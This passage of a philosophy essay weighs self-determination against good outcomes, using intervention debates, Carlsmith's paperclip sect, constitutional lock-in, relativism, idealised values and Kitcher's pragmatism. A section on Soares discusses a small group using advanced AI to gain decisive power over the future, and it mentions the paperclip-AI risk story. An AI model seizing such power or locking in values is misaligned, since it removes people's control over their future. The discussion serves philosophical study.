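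Walzer's reply to his critics, *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), contains a case very like the matched futures. Suppose Algeria has become an oppressive religious dictatorship, and the Swedish government has a chemical that, added to the water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. They would forget their old political and religious culture, feel no loss, and build a state that respected everyone's rights. Walzer thinks Sweden should not use the chemical, because Algerians value their own religion and politics, and Swedes have no standing to override this.

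Most people would probably agree that Sweden shouldn't use the chemical. The case is useful because it excludes Mill's worry that the new freedom won't last, as well as the usual objection that interventions kill people. But it is a poor test of a community's right to govern itself, because drugging people without their consent wrongs each of them, and would be just as wrong if they were ten strangers from different countries.

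Walzer's critics thought he was protecting governments from the people they ruled. David Luban (1980) mocked the idea that a shared history makes a government fit its people, saying that a face under a boot also comes to fit the sole. He starts from individual rights and would allow a war to protect people's basic rights to security and subsistence, provided that it doesn't do disproportionate harm. Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), denies that states have the kind of autonomy people have. He thinks a state's claim to be left alone depends on whether its institutions are just. He would let outsiders interfere with unjust institutions if the interference is likely to make them more just, respects other moral limits and doesn't sacrifice too much else.

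All three would let outsiders stop a massacre. They disagree about ordinary tyranny, where Walzer thinks outsiders should stay out and his critics think it depends on how much harm intervening would do. Walzer may be right about most actual tyrannies, but for a reason his critics could accept, since invasions so often make things worse.

A case of benign annexation makes it easier to see whether a people's control of its institutions matters apart from such harms. One state takes over part of another against the inhabitants' will, and then governs them justly. A. John Simmons thinks this is still wrong, because the inhabitants didn't consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who judge states by whether they secure justice can reply that it seems wrong to us because real annexations are usually violent and unjust. But Anna Stilz argues that people have an interest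 in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities. She does think others may override the priorities of people who reject basic justice.

The encyclopedia entry suggests that this interest might serve only to break ties between institutions that are otherwise equally justified. The matched futures are such a tie, and breaking it would help the process view. But Stilz's interest doesn't break it, because by 2500 both populations affirm their institutions to the same degree.

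### Carlsmith's paperclip lovers

Arguments about intervention usually concern governments that hurt people. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, asks what we owe to people who hurt nobody but whose values seem worthless to us. He is responding to a standard AI risk story in which an AI that cares only about making paperclips kills everyone and turns the universe into paperclips. He points out that the story contains two different fears, that the AI will attack people and that it will fill the future with something pointless.

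To separate them, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, but they spend their money on paperclips and stack boxes of them in their backyards. He thinks a liberal society should leave them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. Wanting to stop them would be a *meddling preference*, a preference about what other people do with what is properly theirs. He would treat a distant civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers in much the same way, even if its members were not very happy.

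Carlsmith doesn't think boundaries should protect cruelty. Nobody may torture a child in the privacy of their home, and a national border doesn't give a government permission to commit genocide. He observes that people who cross a boundary to stop such acts are often protecting another boundary inside it, such as the one around the child. Luban similarly argues that if state borders matter because they protect people, it makes little sense to respect one while a government murders people behind it.

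This gives liberals a principled reason to stop torture while tolerating paperclips, but they still have to decide what counts as harm. Someone who believes that unbelievers go to hell may think atheist parents harm their children much more than any paperclip collector could. Carlsmith admits that liberalism is not neutral about such questions and that answering them requires specific human values.

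He then makes the case harder by supposing that the sect's members are unusually clever and productive, and that everyone else gets richer by trading with them. They have many children and persuade people honestly, and in a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. They will always respect other people's rights, and everyone else will keep a very large backyard, but most of the future's resources will go into paperclips.

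On an outcome view that values joy, love or beauty, this is a disaster. Carlsmith agrees that it would be a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from a future in which the sect seized power by force. For everyone else, it would be more like losing a race to settle empty land than losing a war to an invader. They may compete with the sect for resources and influence, and tell everyone that paperclips are pointless, but they may not attack the sect's members or take their property just because they prefer joy to paperclips. So on Carlsmith's view, people can try hard to prevent a result by fair means and still accept it if it comes about legitimately.

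The distinction between competition and attack is most convincing when there is plenty for everyone. If the sect's purchases left other people's children with nowhere to live, those children would have a complaint even though nobody had broken a law. Carlsmith avoids this problem by giving everyone a large backyard, which is a condition on the outcome as well as on the process.

### Descendants

In his letter to Madison about expiring laws, Jefferson said that by natural law generations relate to each other as independent nations do. If so, a generation that binds its successors is like a foreign power, and the arguments for non-intervention apply to it.

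The comparison's weakness is that Sweden can leave Algeria alone, while parents can't avoid deciding whether their children will exist, what language they'll speak and how much coal will be left. On public debt, one of Jefferson's main concerns, Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements, and that people who enjoy them can fairly inherit some of the cost. A generation can't follow a rule of non-intervention towards the next one, but it can try to leave its successors able to change what they inherit.

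Constitutions often make change difficult on purpose. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect its commitments to human dignity and democracy. Defenders of such rules often compare them to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster used this comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) but later doubted it, because Ulysses tied up only himself, whereas people who write constitutions mostly tie up others. Waldron adds that Ulysses knew what the Sirens would do to him, while citizens disagree about which proposals are dangerous.

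The legal theorist Stephen Holmes has a better defence. He argues that constitutional rules give later people powers as well as restricting them. People who had to agree on how to hold an election before every election might never hold one. This is a good reason to have settled rules for voting, but those rules can work without being permanent. The argument is a weaker reason for entrenching decisions about how people should live.

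Entrenchment can protect minorities from later majorities, but only if the people who write the rules choose the right things to protect. In March 1861 the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred amendments allowing Congress to interfere with slavery in the states. It never came into force, and four years later the country abolished slavery by constitutional amendment. If the ban had come into force and people had respected it, the country could not have passed that later amendment.

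People alive today may have to decide whether to defer to descendants whose values would appal them. Suppose that after a century of free and well-informed debate, the people of 2400 lose all interest in love and art, and devote themselves to paperclips. In another version, they also come to enjoy watching animals suffer.

Future people's conclusions might be evidence that we are wrong. They will probably know much more than we do, and if we could see that they had good reasons for changing their minds, we should take their view seriously, as we would a doctor's. But we can't check their reasons, because the debate hasn't happened yet. We would also be least willing to trust that debate when it led to a conclusion we found monstrous, though people with mistaken values would react the same way to the truth.

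Even if later generations' conclusions are no evidence of what is good, there may be a reason to leave the decision to them. A devout English family in 1650 would have been horrified to learn that most of their descendants would stop going to church. Many Christians today regret this too, but few think the family would have been entitled to prevent it by making disbelief impossible. They can believe that their neighbours ought to be Christians and also that the choice belongs to their neighbours, much as Wollheim's voter can favour policy A and still accept the majority's right to choose B.

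On Carlsmith's principles, then, we may write books in praise of love and art for the people of 2400 to read, but we may not use something like the Swedish chemical to make them agree with us. The cruelty is different because the animals would be victims, so we may do more to protect them. For example, we might entrench laws against cruelty even though our descendants would want to repeal them. People who think only humans have rights will object that this is meddling.

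The outvoted citizen in Wollheim's case can keep campaigning after she loses, but we can't campaign after we die. Our descendants can't argue with us now either, and they will have to live with the result. This weakens the argument that we are entitled to more influence now because we'll have none later.

### Forbidding lock-in

Each generation seems to have reason both to avoid lock-in and to stop later ones from locking anything in, but these aims can conflict. Suppose people today pass a rule against making any law permanent. A later generation that wants lock-in can first repeal the rule, unless the rule can't be repealed, in which case it is itself a permanent law. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge makes the same point about liberal rights: "Locking in inviolable rights is a type of lock-in too." The essay gives the example of computing power. Letting everyone have as much as they like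 may be harmless today, but not if people could one day use it to simulate minds and torture them.

A ban on lock-in can also override a legitimate decision. Everyone alive in 2450 might, after long debate, want to make slavery impossible forever and have found a way to do it. Or a religious population might regard its law as final and think that keeping it open to revision would be a betrayal. In both cases, the ban would let people from the distant past restrict what these later people may choose.

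Mill's *On Liberty* suggests a reply. He thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom doesn't require that a person be free to give up his freedom. The case against lock-in seems even stronger, since a generation that locks in its values gives away the freedom of people who haven't been born. A ban on lock-in also treats generations equally, because each loses the power to decide for all the others, whereas with lock-in one generation takes that power.

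This is a good argument for the ban, but the ban is a constraint, and anyone who accepts it can no longer say that later people may choose whatever they like as long as the process is legitimate. If a later population wants permanence for itself and its children, earlier people will already have ruled out its way of life.

A milder rule might allow a permanent law only if people approve it twice, thirty years apart. That would prevent a temporary enthusiasm from becoming permanent law, but people born after the second vote would be just as bound as they would be by a single vote. Many choices are also permanent without any law. A language that nobody teaches to children usually disappears, and people can't put burnt coal back in the ground. Since every generation makes irreversible choices, anyone proposing a rule against lock-in has to decide which ones matter, and that requires some view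 of what would be good or bad for later generations.

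## Does valuing process lead to relativism?

The view that later generations should choose their own way of life may seem to imply that whatever they choose is good. That would be close to *moral relativism*, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as a culture's, and that no standpoint is privileged. A relativist can say that a civilisation that freely chose cruelty was wrong by our standards, but not that it was simply wrong. Many people would rather give up the process view than accept this.

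Believing that a legitimate process has final value doesn't make anyone a relativist. The risk of relativism comes from the more radical claim that the process determines what counts as good. If that claim is true and two civilisations reach opposite conclusions through legitimate processes, each conclusion seems to be right for the people who reached it.

### Northland and Southland

Two imaginary civilisations, Northland and Southland, are on separate continents and have never interfered with each other. Both spent two centuries arguing about how to live, and the two processes were equally legitimate. By 2500, Northlanders think human nature is raw material that needs shaping. Their children learn an elaborate code of manners and rituals from the age of three, and they admire people who perform their roles perfectly. Southlanders think human nature is fine as it is. They let children follow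 their inclinations, and they admire originality. Each people considers the other's way of bringing up children cruel.

The example borrows from an old Chinese debate that *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* describes. Mencius and Xunzi were both Confucians, but Mencius thought people were naturally good and Xunzi thought they were naturally bad. On the essay's reading, Xunzi argued from coherence. Confucians use traditional rites to move people away from their natural tendencies, which makes sense only if those tendencies are bad. This leaves two positions that hang together and two that supposedly don't:

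| | The rites matter | The rites don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| People are naturally good | Confused: why correct what is already good? | Taoist |
| People are naturally bad | Confucian | Fatalist: people are bad and nothing improves them |

A commenter doubted that the two bad positions are incoherent, and Mencius is a good counterexample. He thought people are born with the beginnings of goodness, which die like sprouts if nobody tends them.

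The essay defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible by its own standards. It suggests that there is more than one endpoint, because there are probably no arguments that would persuade everybody. Facts will rule out some candidates. If markets solve a problem better than anything else, a society that tries something else will probably give it up eventually. But a perfectly informed Confucian and a perfectly informed Taoist might each decide to stay as they are. One consistent tradition might conclude that suffering matters so much that the universe should contain no life, and another that it should contain as much happy life as possible.

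Suppose, then, that the Northlanders and Southlanders know all the facts about child development, have heard each other's best arguments, and still disagree.

### Four verdicts

The two peoples clearly disagree. Some writers call this sort of disagreement "descriptive relativism", but one side could still be right. Relativists in the stronger sense think that neither side is right except by some particular standard.

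The crudest version of relativism makes each person's opinion the standard. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, objects that if an act is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it, you can never be mistaken, so you can't make moral progress and have no reason to reflect. The objection also applies to whole peoples. If the Northlanders' opinions had been correct for Northland all along, it is hard to see what mistakes their two centuries of argument could have corrected.

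Gilbert Harman's *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) avoids this problem. Harman thinks that when we say somebody ought to do something, we assume they share an implicit agreement with us that gives them a reason to do it. People can be wrong about what their agreement requires, so Northlanders can have something to argue about. But whether a parent ought to teach a child the rites is relative to an agreement, just as a train passenger is moving relative to the ground but not to the train. It makes no sense to ask whether the passenger is *really* moving. On this view, Southlanders can detest Northland's schools, but they can't properly say that a Northland parent ought not to use them.

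Harman's relativism does not help a defender of process, because on his view only the agreement people now have matters, not how they reached it. He even suggests that agreements reflect bargaining power. Rich and poor could both accept a rule against harming others, but the rich would resist a strong duty to help, and he thinks this is why people consider harming others worse than refusing to help them. If a ruler had imposed the rites and Northlanders had come to accept them, the rites would have the same standing on Harman's view as they do after two centuries of free argument.

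David Wong's *Natural Moralities* (2006) defends a relativism with limits. Wong thinks moralities exist to help people cooperate and to give them ideals worth living by. Many different moralities can do this adequately, but human nature rules out many others. An adequate morality must also be justifiable to the people it governs without relying on falsehoods. Wong would probably accept both Northland and Southland, since he thinks a morality can be adequate whether it emphasises community or individual rights. If Northland's schools taught that some families were born to serve others because their blood was inferior, he could reject that teaching, however freely people had debated the curriculum. His limits apply to a morality's content and justification, so a fair history isn't enough to meet them.

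*Constructivism* is the view that the result of a specified procedure of reasoning determines moral truths rather than discovering them, so whether it leads to relativism depends on the procedure. In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), Rawls asks what principles free and equal people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. He says there are no facts about justice apart from this procedure. But he designed it for democratic societies, whose citizens already see themselves as free and equal. Northlanders may see themselves first as daughters, teachers or magistrates. If so, either the procedure doesn't apply to them or using it means judging them by an ideal they reject.

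According to Sharon Street's constructivism, a person's reasons for action follow from what that person already values, together with the facts. So both peoples may be right about their own reasons. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wanted above all to torture people, would have reason to torture them, though she thinks real human beings are hardly ever like this.

Neither Rawls nor Street requires anyone to carry out the procedure. The benevolent ruler could work out the answer alone, as he could with Mill's test for comparing activities, so this kind of constructivism gives no reason to prefer one of the matched futures over the other.

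A realist about process can give that reason. She thinks legitimate development has final value everywhere, whatever anybody believes about it. On her view, Northland's history and Southland's both have something good about them, and which people bring up children better is a separate question. If the rites do children serious harm, Northland's conclusion is mistaken, and not only by Southland's standards. Similarly, a teacher may think it valuable for pupils to work out their own answers without thinking that all the answers are right.

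This view is far from relativism. Suppose there is a third civilisation, Eastland, whose people believe that God dictated their laws and that arguing about them is blasphemy. A relativist would say that argument has no value by Eastland's standards. The realist has to say that the Eastlanders are missing something valuable and don't know it, which they might call arrogant.

### Tolerance

People sometimes become relativists because they want to be tolerant. In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams attacks an argument that he associates with anthropologists and some liberal colonial administrators. Its premise is that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and its conclusion is that it is wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with another. But the conclusion uses "wrong" in the non-relative sense that the premise rules out.

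Suppose Southland's morality requires people to rescue children from cruelty anywhere in the world. Invading Northland is then right by Southland's standards. A relativist can say that the invasion is wrong by Northland's standards, but the Southlanders already know that. He can say that they ought to stay at home only if something in their own morality requires it. Wong argues that most moralities need to value a willingness to get along with people who disagree with us, but this reason for tolerance comes from that value and not from relativism. A realist who thinks Northland's schools are cruel can still oppose an invasion for any of Walzer's or Carlsmith's reasons for leaving other people alone.

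In *The Truth in Relativism* (1975), Williams argues that relativism is partly right. He distinguishes "real" from "notional" confrontations between ways of life. A way of life is a real option for people if they could adopt it in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so our confrontation with those lives is notional. He thinks there is little point in calling such a life right or wrong, because nothing we do depends on the answer.

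Northlanders who can visit Southland face a real confrontation. Our relationship with people in the year 5000 is harder to classify. We can't live as they will, which makes their values seem as remote as a samurai's. But unlike the samurai's values, theirs depend partly on what we do. So Williams's reason for withholding judgement about remote ways of life is much weaker for future ones.

### Idealising subjectivism

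A defender of the claim that process determines what is good might reply that Northland's and Southland's debates, although legitimate, were far from ideal, and that ideal debates in both places might have reached the same conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about convergence apply to this reply. The defender would also need to explain why an ideal process should have any authority.

Philosophers have studied this question mainly for individuals. *Idealising subjectivism* is the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of improvement, such as learning all the relevant facts. The "because" distinguishes this view from realism. A realist can also think that a well-informed person would value the right things, but he thinks she would value them because she had noticed that they were good.

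In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage would be bad for her, and a subjectivist can say so without appealing to any independent standard of a good life, because she wouldn't want it if she knew what it would be like.

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asks what entitles a subjectivist to replace the woman's actual desires with improved ones. He compares this to putting a new battery in your watch, which makes sense because there is a right time and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a new battery would be pointless. Likewise, improving her desires makes sense if they are a means of finding out what is good for her. But if her desires *make* things good for her, it is hard to see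 what is wrong with the ones she has.

Subjectivists could reply that improved desires lead to more plausible verdicts about what is good for people. Enoch thinks this reply is ad hoc, because it means adjusting the procedure until it gives the answers one already wanted. Subjectivists could also point out that people try to learn more before making important choices. Enoch answers that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value. He concedes that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position.

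Sobel agrees that idealisation has to aim at independent facts, but he thinks these are facts about what an option would be like, not about its value. Suppose you want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. You might cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. You could do all this without any idea which flavour she ought to prefer. The precautions make sure she is responding to the ice cream and not to something else, such as the taste of toothpaste. Similarly, if someone wants to marry because she has a false picture of marriage, her desire isn't really for the marriage she would get.

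Enoch answered Sobel in a further paper, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which maintains his objection. Sobel's reply is fairly convincing for ice cream but less helpful for whole ways of life, partly because of a problem Sobel had raised in earlier work. Nobody can have an accurate impression of every possible first kiss, because after a few kisses she can no longer experience one as a first. The problem is worse for upbringings. A Southlander can visit Northland and learn the rites as an adult, but she can't find out what it is like to have grown up with them and never known anything else. So it may be impossible for anyone to sample both childhoods fairly.

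### Which idealisation?

Even if idealising is justified, somebody has to choose a procedure for it. Carlsmith considers three ways to make that choice and finds a problem with each.

It is hard to find a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes. The obvious candidate is to give people all the facts, but a being that knew all the facts would hardly be a person. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and who can explain only that it is a bit like happiness. We can't easily tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. People's values might also depend on the order in which they learned the facts. And knowing the facts isn't enough to settle conflicts between the things a person wants. If we add that she should be calm or empathetic,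 we have to explain why those traits matter, and our explanation will probably depend on our own values.

We could instead let people's present attitudes determine the procedure. But people are often as confused about how to reflect as they are about what to want. This option also makes their views about reflection infallible, yet it seems reasonable for someone to start doubting a way of thinking he trusts if he finds that it would lead him to give up something he loves. And some people would choose a procedure that closed their minds early and left them permanently deceived.

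Finally, we could use the procedure that people would choose after being idealised. This is circular, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best one. People idealised by some procedures would endorse those procedures, but that proves little, because successful brainwashing can also leave its victims certain that they are right. Extra checks don't help, since each check might need checking. If ten copies of you could settle the matter by thinking for a thousand years, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years might settle it better.

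Carlsmith doesn't conclude that anything goes. He doubts that any plausible idealised version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks. But he thinks we should treat our idealised selves as advisers rather than judges. He imagines a civilisation of ghostly copies of himself, with unlimited time to explore and argue. He would trust their reports a great deal at first, and less as they became harder to understand. At some point there would no longer be a fact for him to discover about whether they had gone wrong, and he would have to decide.

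If something like this is true of a civilisation, it gives the process view what Rawls and Street don't. The ruler couldn't work out in his study what his people ought to value, because there would be no answer until somebody chose. But this version of the claim is also the closest to relativism. Northland and Southland would each settle the matter for themselves by choosing, and there would be nothing further for either to be right about. A defender of process also has to say whose choice counts, and why the ruler's couldn't settle the matter for everybody else. A subjectivist would presumably say that people's standards have to be their own, but by 2500 the ruler's people have adopted his standards as their own.

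### Fingerprints on the future

AI researchers have argued about whether anybody can choose a process without also choosing values. Nate Soares thinks a small group may have to use advanced AI to stop other people from building AI that would destroy humanity, which would give the group enormous power over the future. In his 2022 essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, he says the group shouldn't lock in its own morals, or those of any company or nation, but should make the world safe and then hand the future over to a healthy process that allows for moral growth. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago.

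Soares avoids describing a particular process, because he finds that people hear any specific plan as another political party's programme. But he mentions *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agreed. This is roughly idealising subjectivism for a whole species. Soares guesses that it would make little difference if the AI started from him alone, because his idealised self would probably tell it to consult everyone else.

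A commenter predicted that his own extrapolated wishes, his wife's, Joe Biden's and Vladimir Putin's would all be quite different. Another replied that all four people would get the same future if the AI extrapolated only what all human minds have in common, but would probably get different ones if it extrapolated each person's particular values.

This illustrates the main objection to Soares's proposal, that no procedure is neutral. One critic argued that there are many ways to let values develop, that most of them are terrible, and that picking a good one means relying on our own values. The critic saw this as a reason to be honest, not to despair. A defender replied that Soares had never proposed a process with no basis in human values. The defender took his point to be that the people in charge of the AI shouldn't favour their own present values over everyone else's, or over the values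 people would come to hold if they understood morality better. The defender expected people to agree on the most important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and thought that where they differ only in taste, as with ice cream, they could live differently.

The two also disagreed about what moral uncertainty is. The defender compared morality to the rules of chess, which a player can be wrong about. The critic replied that a player can look up the rules of chess, but that he himself could learn everything about fish and still be unsure whether to care about their suffering. Another commenter thought the critic was assuming that there are no moral facts, and suggested that "good" might pick out a stable pattern in the world, as "tiger" does, which people can investigate about as neutrally as they investigate tigers.

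One commenter objected to the Roman example, saying that locking in Roman values would have been no tragedy for a Roman. Someone replied that Romans would have changed their minds on reflection, and that Rome fixing its values for good would be like a five-year-old making a binding career choice. But the changes in values after Rome don't show that Romans would have changed theirs through reflection. A conquered people's descendants may adopt the conquerors' values, for example, and that doesn't show what their ancestors would have concluded.

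The critics are right that choosing a procedure expresses values. Suppose Northland and Southland have to make a joint decision about children who live between them. Giving everyone over twelve an equal vote after an open debate already reflects Southland's idea of a person, while having the heads of families meet and speak in order of age reflects Northland's. Even if they ban threats, someone has to decide what counts as a threat, and Southlanders may think that a parent who withholds affection from a disobedient child is threatening the child.

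But a process can be impartial between people without being neutral between values. The rules of basketball favour tall players, but a referee can still apply them without favouring either team. Soares's proposal mostly needs this kind of impartiality. Likewise, someone who thinks legitimate development has final value doesn't need a neutral procedure, since her view is itself a claim about value that Eastlanders reject. Neutrality matters much more to someone who says the procedure determines what is good, because if we chose the procedure for respecting equality, then equality was already good before the procedure began.

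Another worry is that whoever hands people a process still influences them through its rules. Suppose the benevolent ruler had written the rules for two centuries of debate, and made everyone follow them, instead of imposing a constitution. His people would have had much more say than in the original story, but he would have decided who could speak and what counted as winning. If they could change his rules as they went along, his influence might eventually become very small. A group that followed Soares's advice would be in the same position. It couldn't avoid having some influence, but it could make that influence easy to undo.

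### Kitcher and Dewey

All these proposals concern where a civilisation's values would end up. Philip Kitcher, following the American pragmatist John Dewey, thinks moral progress doesn't need a destination. In a lecture summary published by Temple University, he distinguishes *teleological progress*, which means getting closer to a goal, from *pragmatic progress*, which means solving some of your present problems. Medicine can improve by curing diseases even if nobody can describe perfect health. Thomas points out that Kitcher's account of ethics starts from progress instead of truth. Kitcher's view is also less fatalistic than an older one, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, that history moves towards a goal of its own and people can do little to help or hinder it.

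On this approach, Northland and Southland can both make progress without getting closer to each other. But Kitcher doesn't leave each culture to judge its own success. *Pragmatism and moral progress* (2013) contrasts Dewey, who thought people could apply the methods of successful science to morals and politics, with Richard Rorty, a later pragmatist who avoided judging progress independently of a particular culture's biases. Kitcher sides with Dewey and describes a method.

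*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) explains the method, which Kitcher calls *democratic contractualism*. It begins when somebody complains about a situation. The others decide whether the problem is urgent, and if it is, they propose solutions and try them until they find one that everyone affected would accept. Everyone affected has to take part, know the relevant facts, and treat the others with sympathy and as equals. A change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of further decisions made in this way. A dictator's reforms wouldn't count as progressive if he made them permanent, because nobody would be making any further decisions.

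Kitcher finds his method by studying clear cases of progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the movements for women's and gay rights. According to the paper, this is risky because those movements may have had no single method in common. It also requires us to judge that abolition was progress before we know which procedure makes it progress. The method then looks like Enoch's watch, with history as the clock we set it by. Kitcher's defenders could reply that a linguist learns a grammar from sentences that speakers accept as correct, even though the grammar makes them correct.

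Kitcher has no final goal to measure distance from, so it is less obvious how he can recognise regress. Some cases are easy. When Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies, he brought back a problem that people had already solved, and the people he enslaved would never have agreed to it. Regress is harder to recognise when a society gets worse and nobody complains. Suppose that over a century Southlanders come to believe that originality suits boys better than girls. At first girls object, but their granddaughters don't, and fewer people bring problems to the meeting each year, so Southland would seem to be improving if we judged it only by the number of complaints.

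Kitcher calls this *false consciousness*. It occurs when a society reserves some ideals for one group, members of another group could benefit from pursuing them, and at least some of those members accept that the ideals aren't for them. He blames it on earlier conversations that didn't treat everybody as equals. He proposes that societies review such restrictions from time to time, even when nobody objects. So he can call the change in Southland a regress, because the granddaughters' acceptance comes from a process that broke the rules.

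Northland is more difficult, because a younger sister there may be content to let her brother speak for the family, as the rites require. Kitcher accepts that every upbringing confines people to some extent, so he needs to say which restrictions are illegitimate. He says they are the ones people wouldn't accept in a conversation between informed and sympathetic equals. But Northlanders deny that a sister and brother should speak as equals, so his test for regress depends on a value that one of the two civilisations rejects. It also depends on what people would say in a conversation they haven't had, which raises Carlsmith's problem of choosing an idealisation again.

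Still, Kitcher's approach gives the two peoples a starting point. Suppose Northland teenagers start running away to Southland, and some Southland parents, worn out by their children, start sending them to Northland schools. Both governments would recognise a problem, and they might agree on an age at which children can choose where to live, even if they never settled whether people are naturally good. But they would first have to decide whether the teenagers may speak in the discussions.

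## How much outcome may be given up for process?

Someone can think that process has final value without being a relativist, but she then has to say how much. She can't work this out from the matched futures, because even a tiny preference for process would decide between them. She needs a case in which the better process has the worse outcome.

In an invented example, a civilisation's future will be worth 60 if it works out its own institutions and 90 if a ruler imposes his. The numbers cover everything in the two futures except any value from the process itself, and extinction is worth zero. On the outcome view, the imposed future is better.

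### Four ways of combining them

A defender of process could add a fixed *bonus* to the value of any future that a civilisation reaches legitimately. The self-made future is then better if the bonus is more than 30. She could also use a *multiplier*, and count only a fraction of the value of an imposed future's contents. The self-made future is then better if that fraction is below two-thirds. She could give process *strict priority*, so that outcomes matter only when choosing between equally legitimate processes. Or she could accept a *constraint with a threshold*, which forbids anyone to impose a future unless the gain is large enough.

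All four can favour the self-made future in this case and still disagree about others. The table assumes a bonus of 40, a multiplier of 60% and a threshold of 40.

| | Self-made 60, imposed 90 | Self-made 60,000, imposed 90,000 | Self-made 60, imposed 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Self-made (100 to 90) | Imposed (60,040 to 90,000) | Imposed (100 to 900) |
| Multiplier | Self-made (60 to 54) | Self-made (60,000 to 54,000) | Imposed (60 to 540) |
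| Strict priority | Self-made | Self-made | Self-made |
| Constraint with a threshold | Ruler may not impose (gain of 30) | Ruler may impose (gain of 30,000) | Ruler may impose (gain of 840) |

In the middle column both futures are worth 1,000 times as much, perhaps because they contain 1,000 times as many people. The bonus has to exceed 30,000 to make a difference, while the multiplier still only has to be below two-thirds. (If we had merely changed the units, like someone converting kilometres to metres, the bonus would have grown too.)

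Whether the value of process should grow with the population depends on why process is valuable. If living in a self-made future is good for each person in it, then more people means more of that good. But if the ruler's wrong was to override the people of his own time, the value lost doesn't depend on how many descendants they have. It was hard to explain with the earlier arguments how a good process benefits people who took no part in it, so a defender of process may have to accept something like the fixed bonus, which hardly matters when the future is very large.

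The multiplier also goes wrong when futures are bad. Suppose the self-made future is worth −60 and the imposed one −90. Counting the imposed future at 60% raises it to −54, so it ranks above the self-made one only because it was imposed. A defender could apply the multiplier only to good futures, but would then need a different rule for bad ones.

### Priority and thresholds

Strict priority is the most uncompromising form of the process view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a similar absolutism about duties and notes that Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

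Even people who could accept that saying may find the view hard to apply when they are unsure what justice requires. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, raises this problem for anyone who tries to represent a constraint by giving violations an enormous negative value. Suppose you may not break a certain moral rule even to save a million lives. Breaking it must then count as worse than a million deaths. Now suppose you can save ten thousand people by doing something that has a 1% chance of breaking the rule. That chance is worse in expectation than ten thousand deaths, so you would have to let the ten thousand people die.

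Strict priority for legitimacy is worse still, because any chance of acting illegitimately, however small, then outweighs any number of lives. No civilisation has a clean history and legitimacy seems to come in degrees, so people would nearly always be choosing between processes that differ slightly in legitimacy, and they would have to pick the more legitimate one even if it led to a famine.

A threshold avoids this, but someone has to specify where it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why it should be permissible to torture an innocent person to save a thousand lives but not nine hundred. It also describes an odd result. If you are one life short of the threshold, it would apparently be permissible to put one more person in danger and then kill an innocent person to save everyone in danger.

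The same trick works for futures. Suppose a foreign power wants to take over a country for the country's own good. The takeover would raise the value of the country's future from 60 to 90, a gain of 30, which is below the threshold of 40. But the foreign power has been sending the country doctors, which it is free to stop doing. Without them, the country's self-made future would be worth only 49, so the gain from a takeover would be 41. A defender of the threshold should say that an imposer can't count a gain it created by making the alternative worse. That rule is sensible but hard to apply to real empires, which often impoverished the places they later claimed to be improving.

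The threshold could also vary, so that a more serious wrong needs a larger gain to justify it. Outsiders could then impose traffic laws for a smaller gain than they would need to impose a religion. This is more plausible than a single threshold, but according to the encyclopedia entry, it may give exactly the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does, in which case the constraint would amount to a complicated way of adding that weight.

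### When the ruler might fail

So far the ruler has been certain to succeed. Suppose instead that he succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise produces nothing of value. The imposed future is then worth 90*p* on average. If *p* is below two-thirds, this is less than 60, and the self-made future is better even on the outcome view.

If an imposed future also counts for only a fraction *d* of its contents, the self-made future wins when

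$$90 \times p \times d < 60$$

Suppose the ruler has an 80% chance of success and an imposed future counts for 80% of its value. Either factor alone would leave his future worth 72, but together they reduce it to 57.6. So someone who values process only moderately and has only moderate doubts about the ruler can reasonably reject him. We also can't tell from their decision how much they value process, since a sceptic who cared only about results might have decided the same way.

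The critical probability rises if failure is worse than nothing. If a ruler's failure would leave behind a tyranny worth −90, he needs a five in six chance of success before he is the better choice on the outcome view. But self-government can fail too, which lowers the chance of success the ruler needs. If it has only a 75% chance of producing the future worth 60, and otherwise produces nothing, then a ruler whose failure would also produce nothing needs only a 50% chance.

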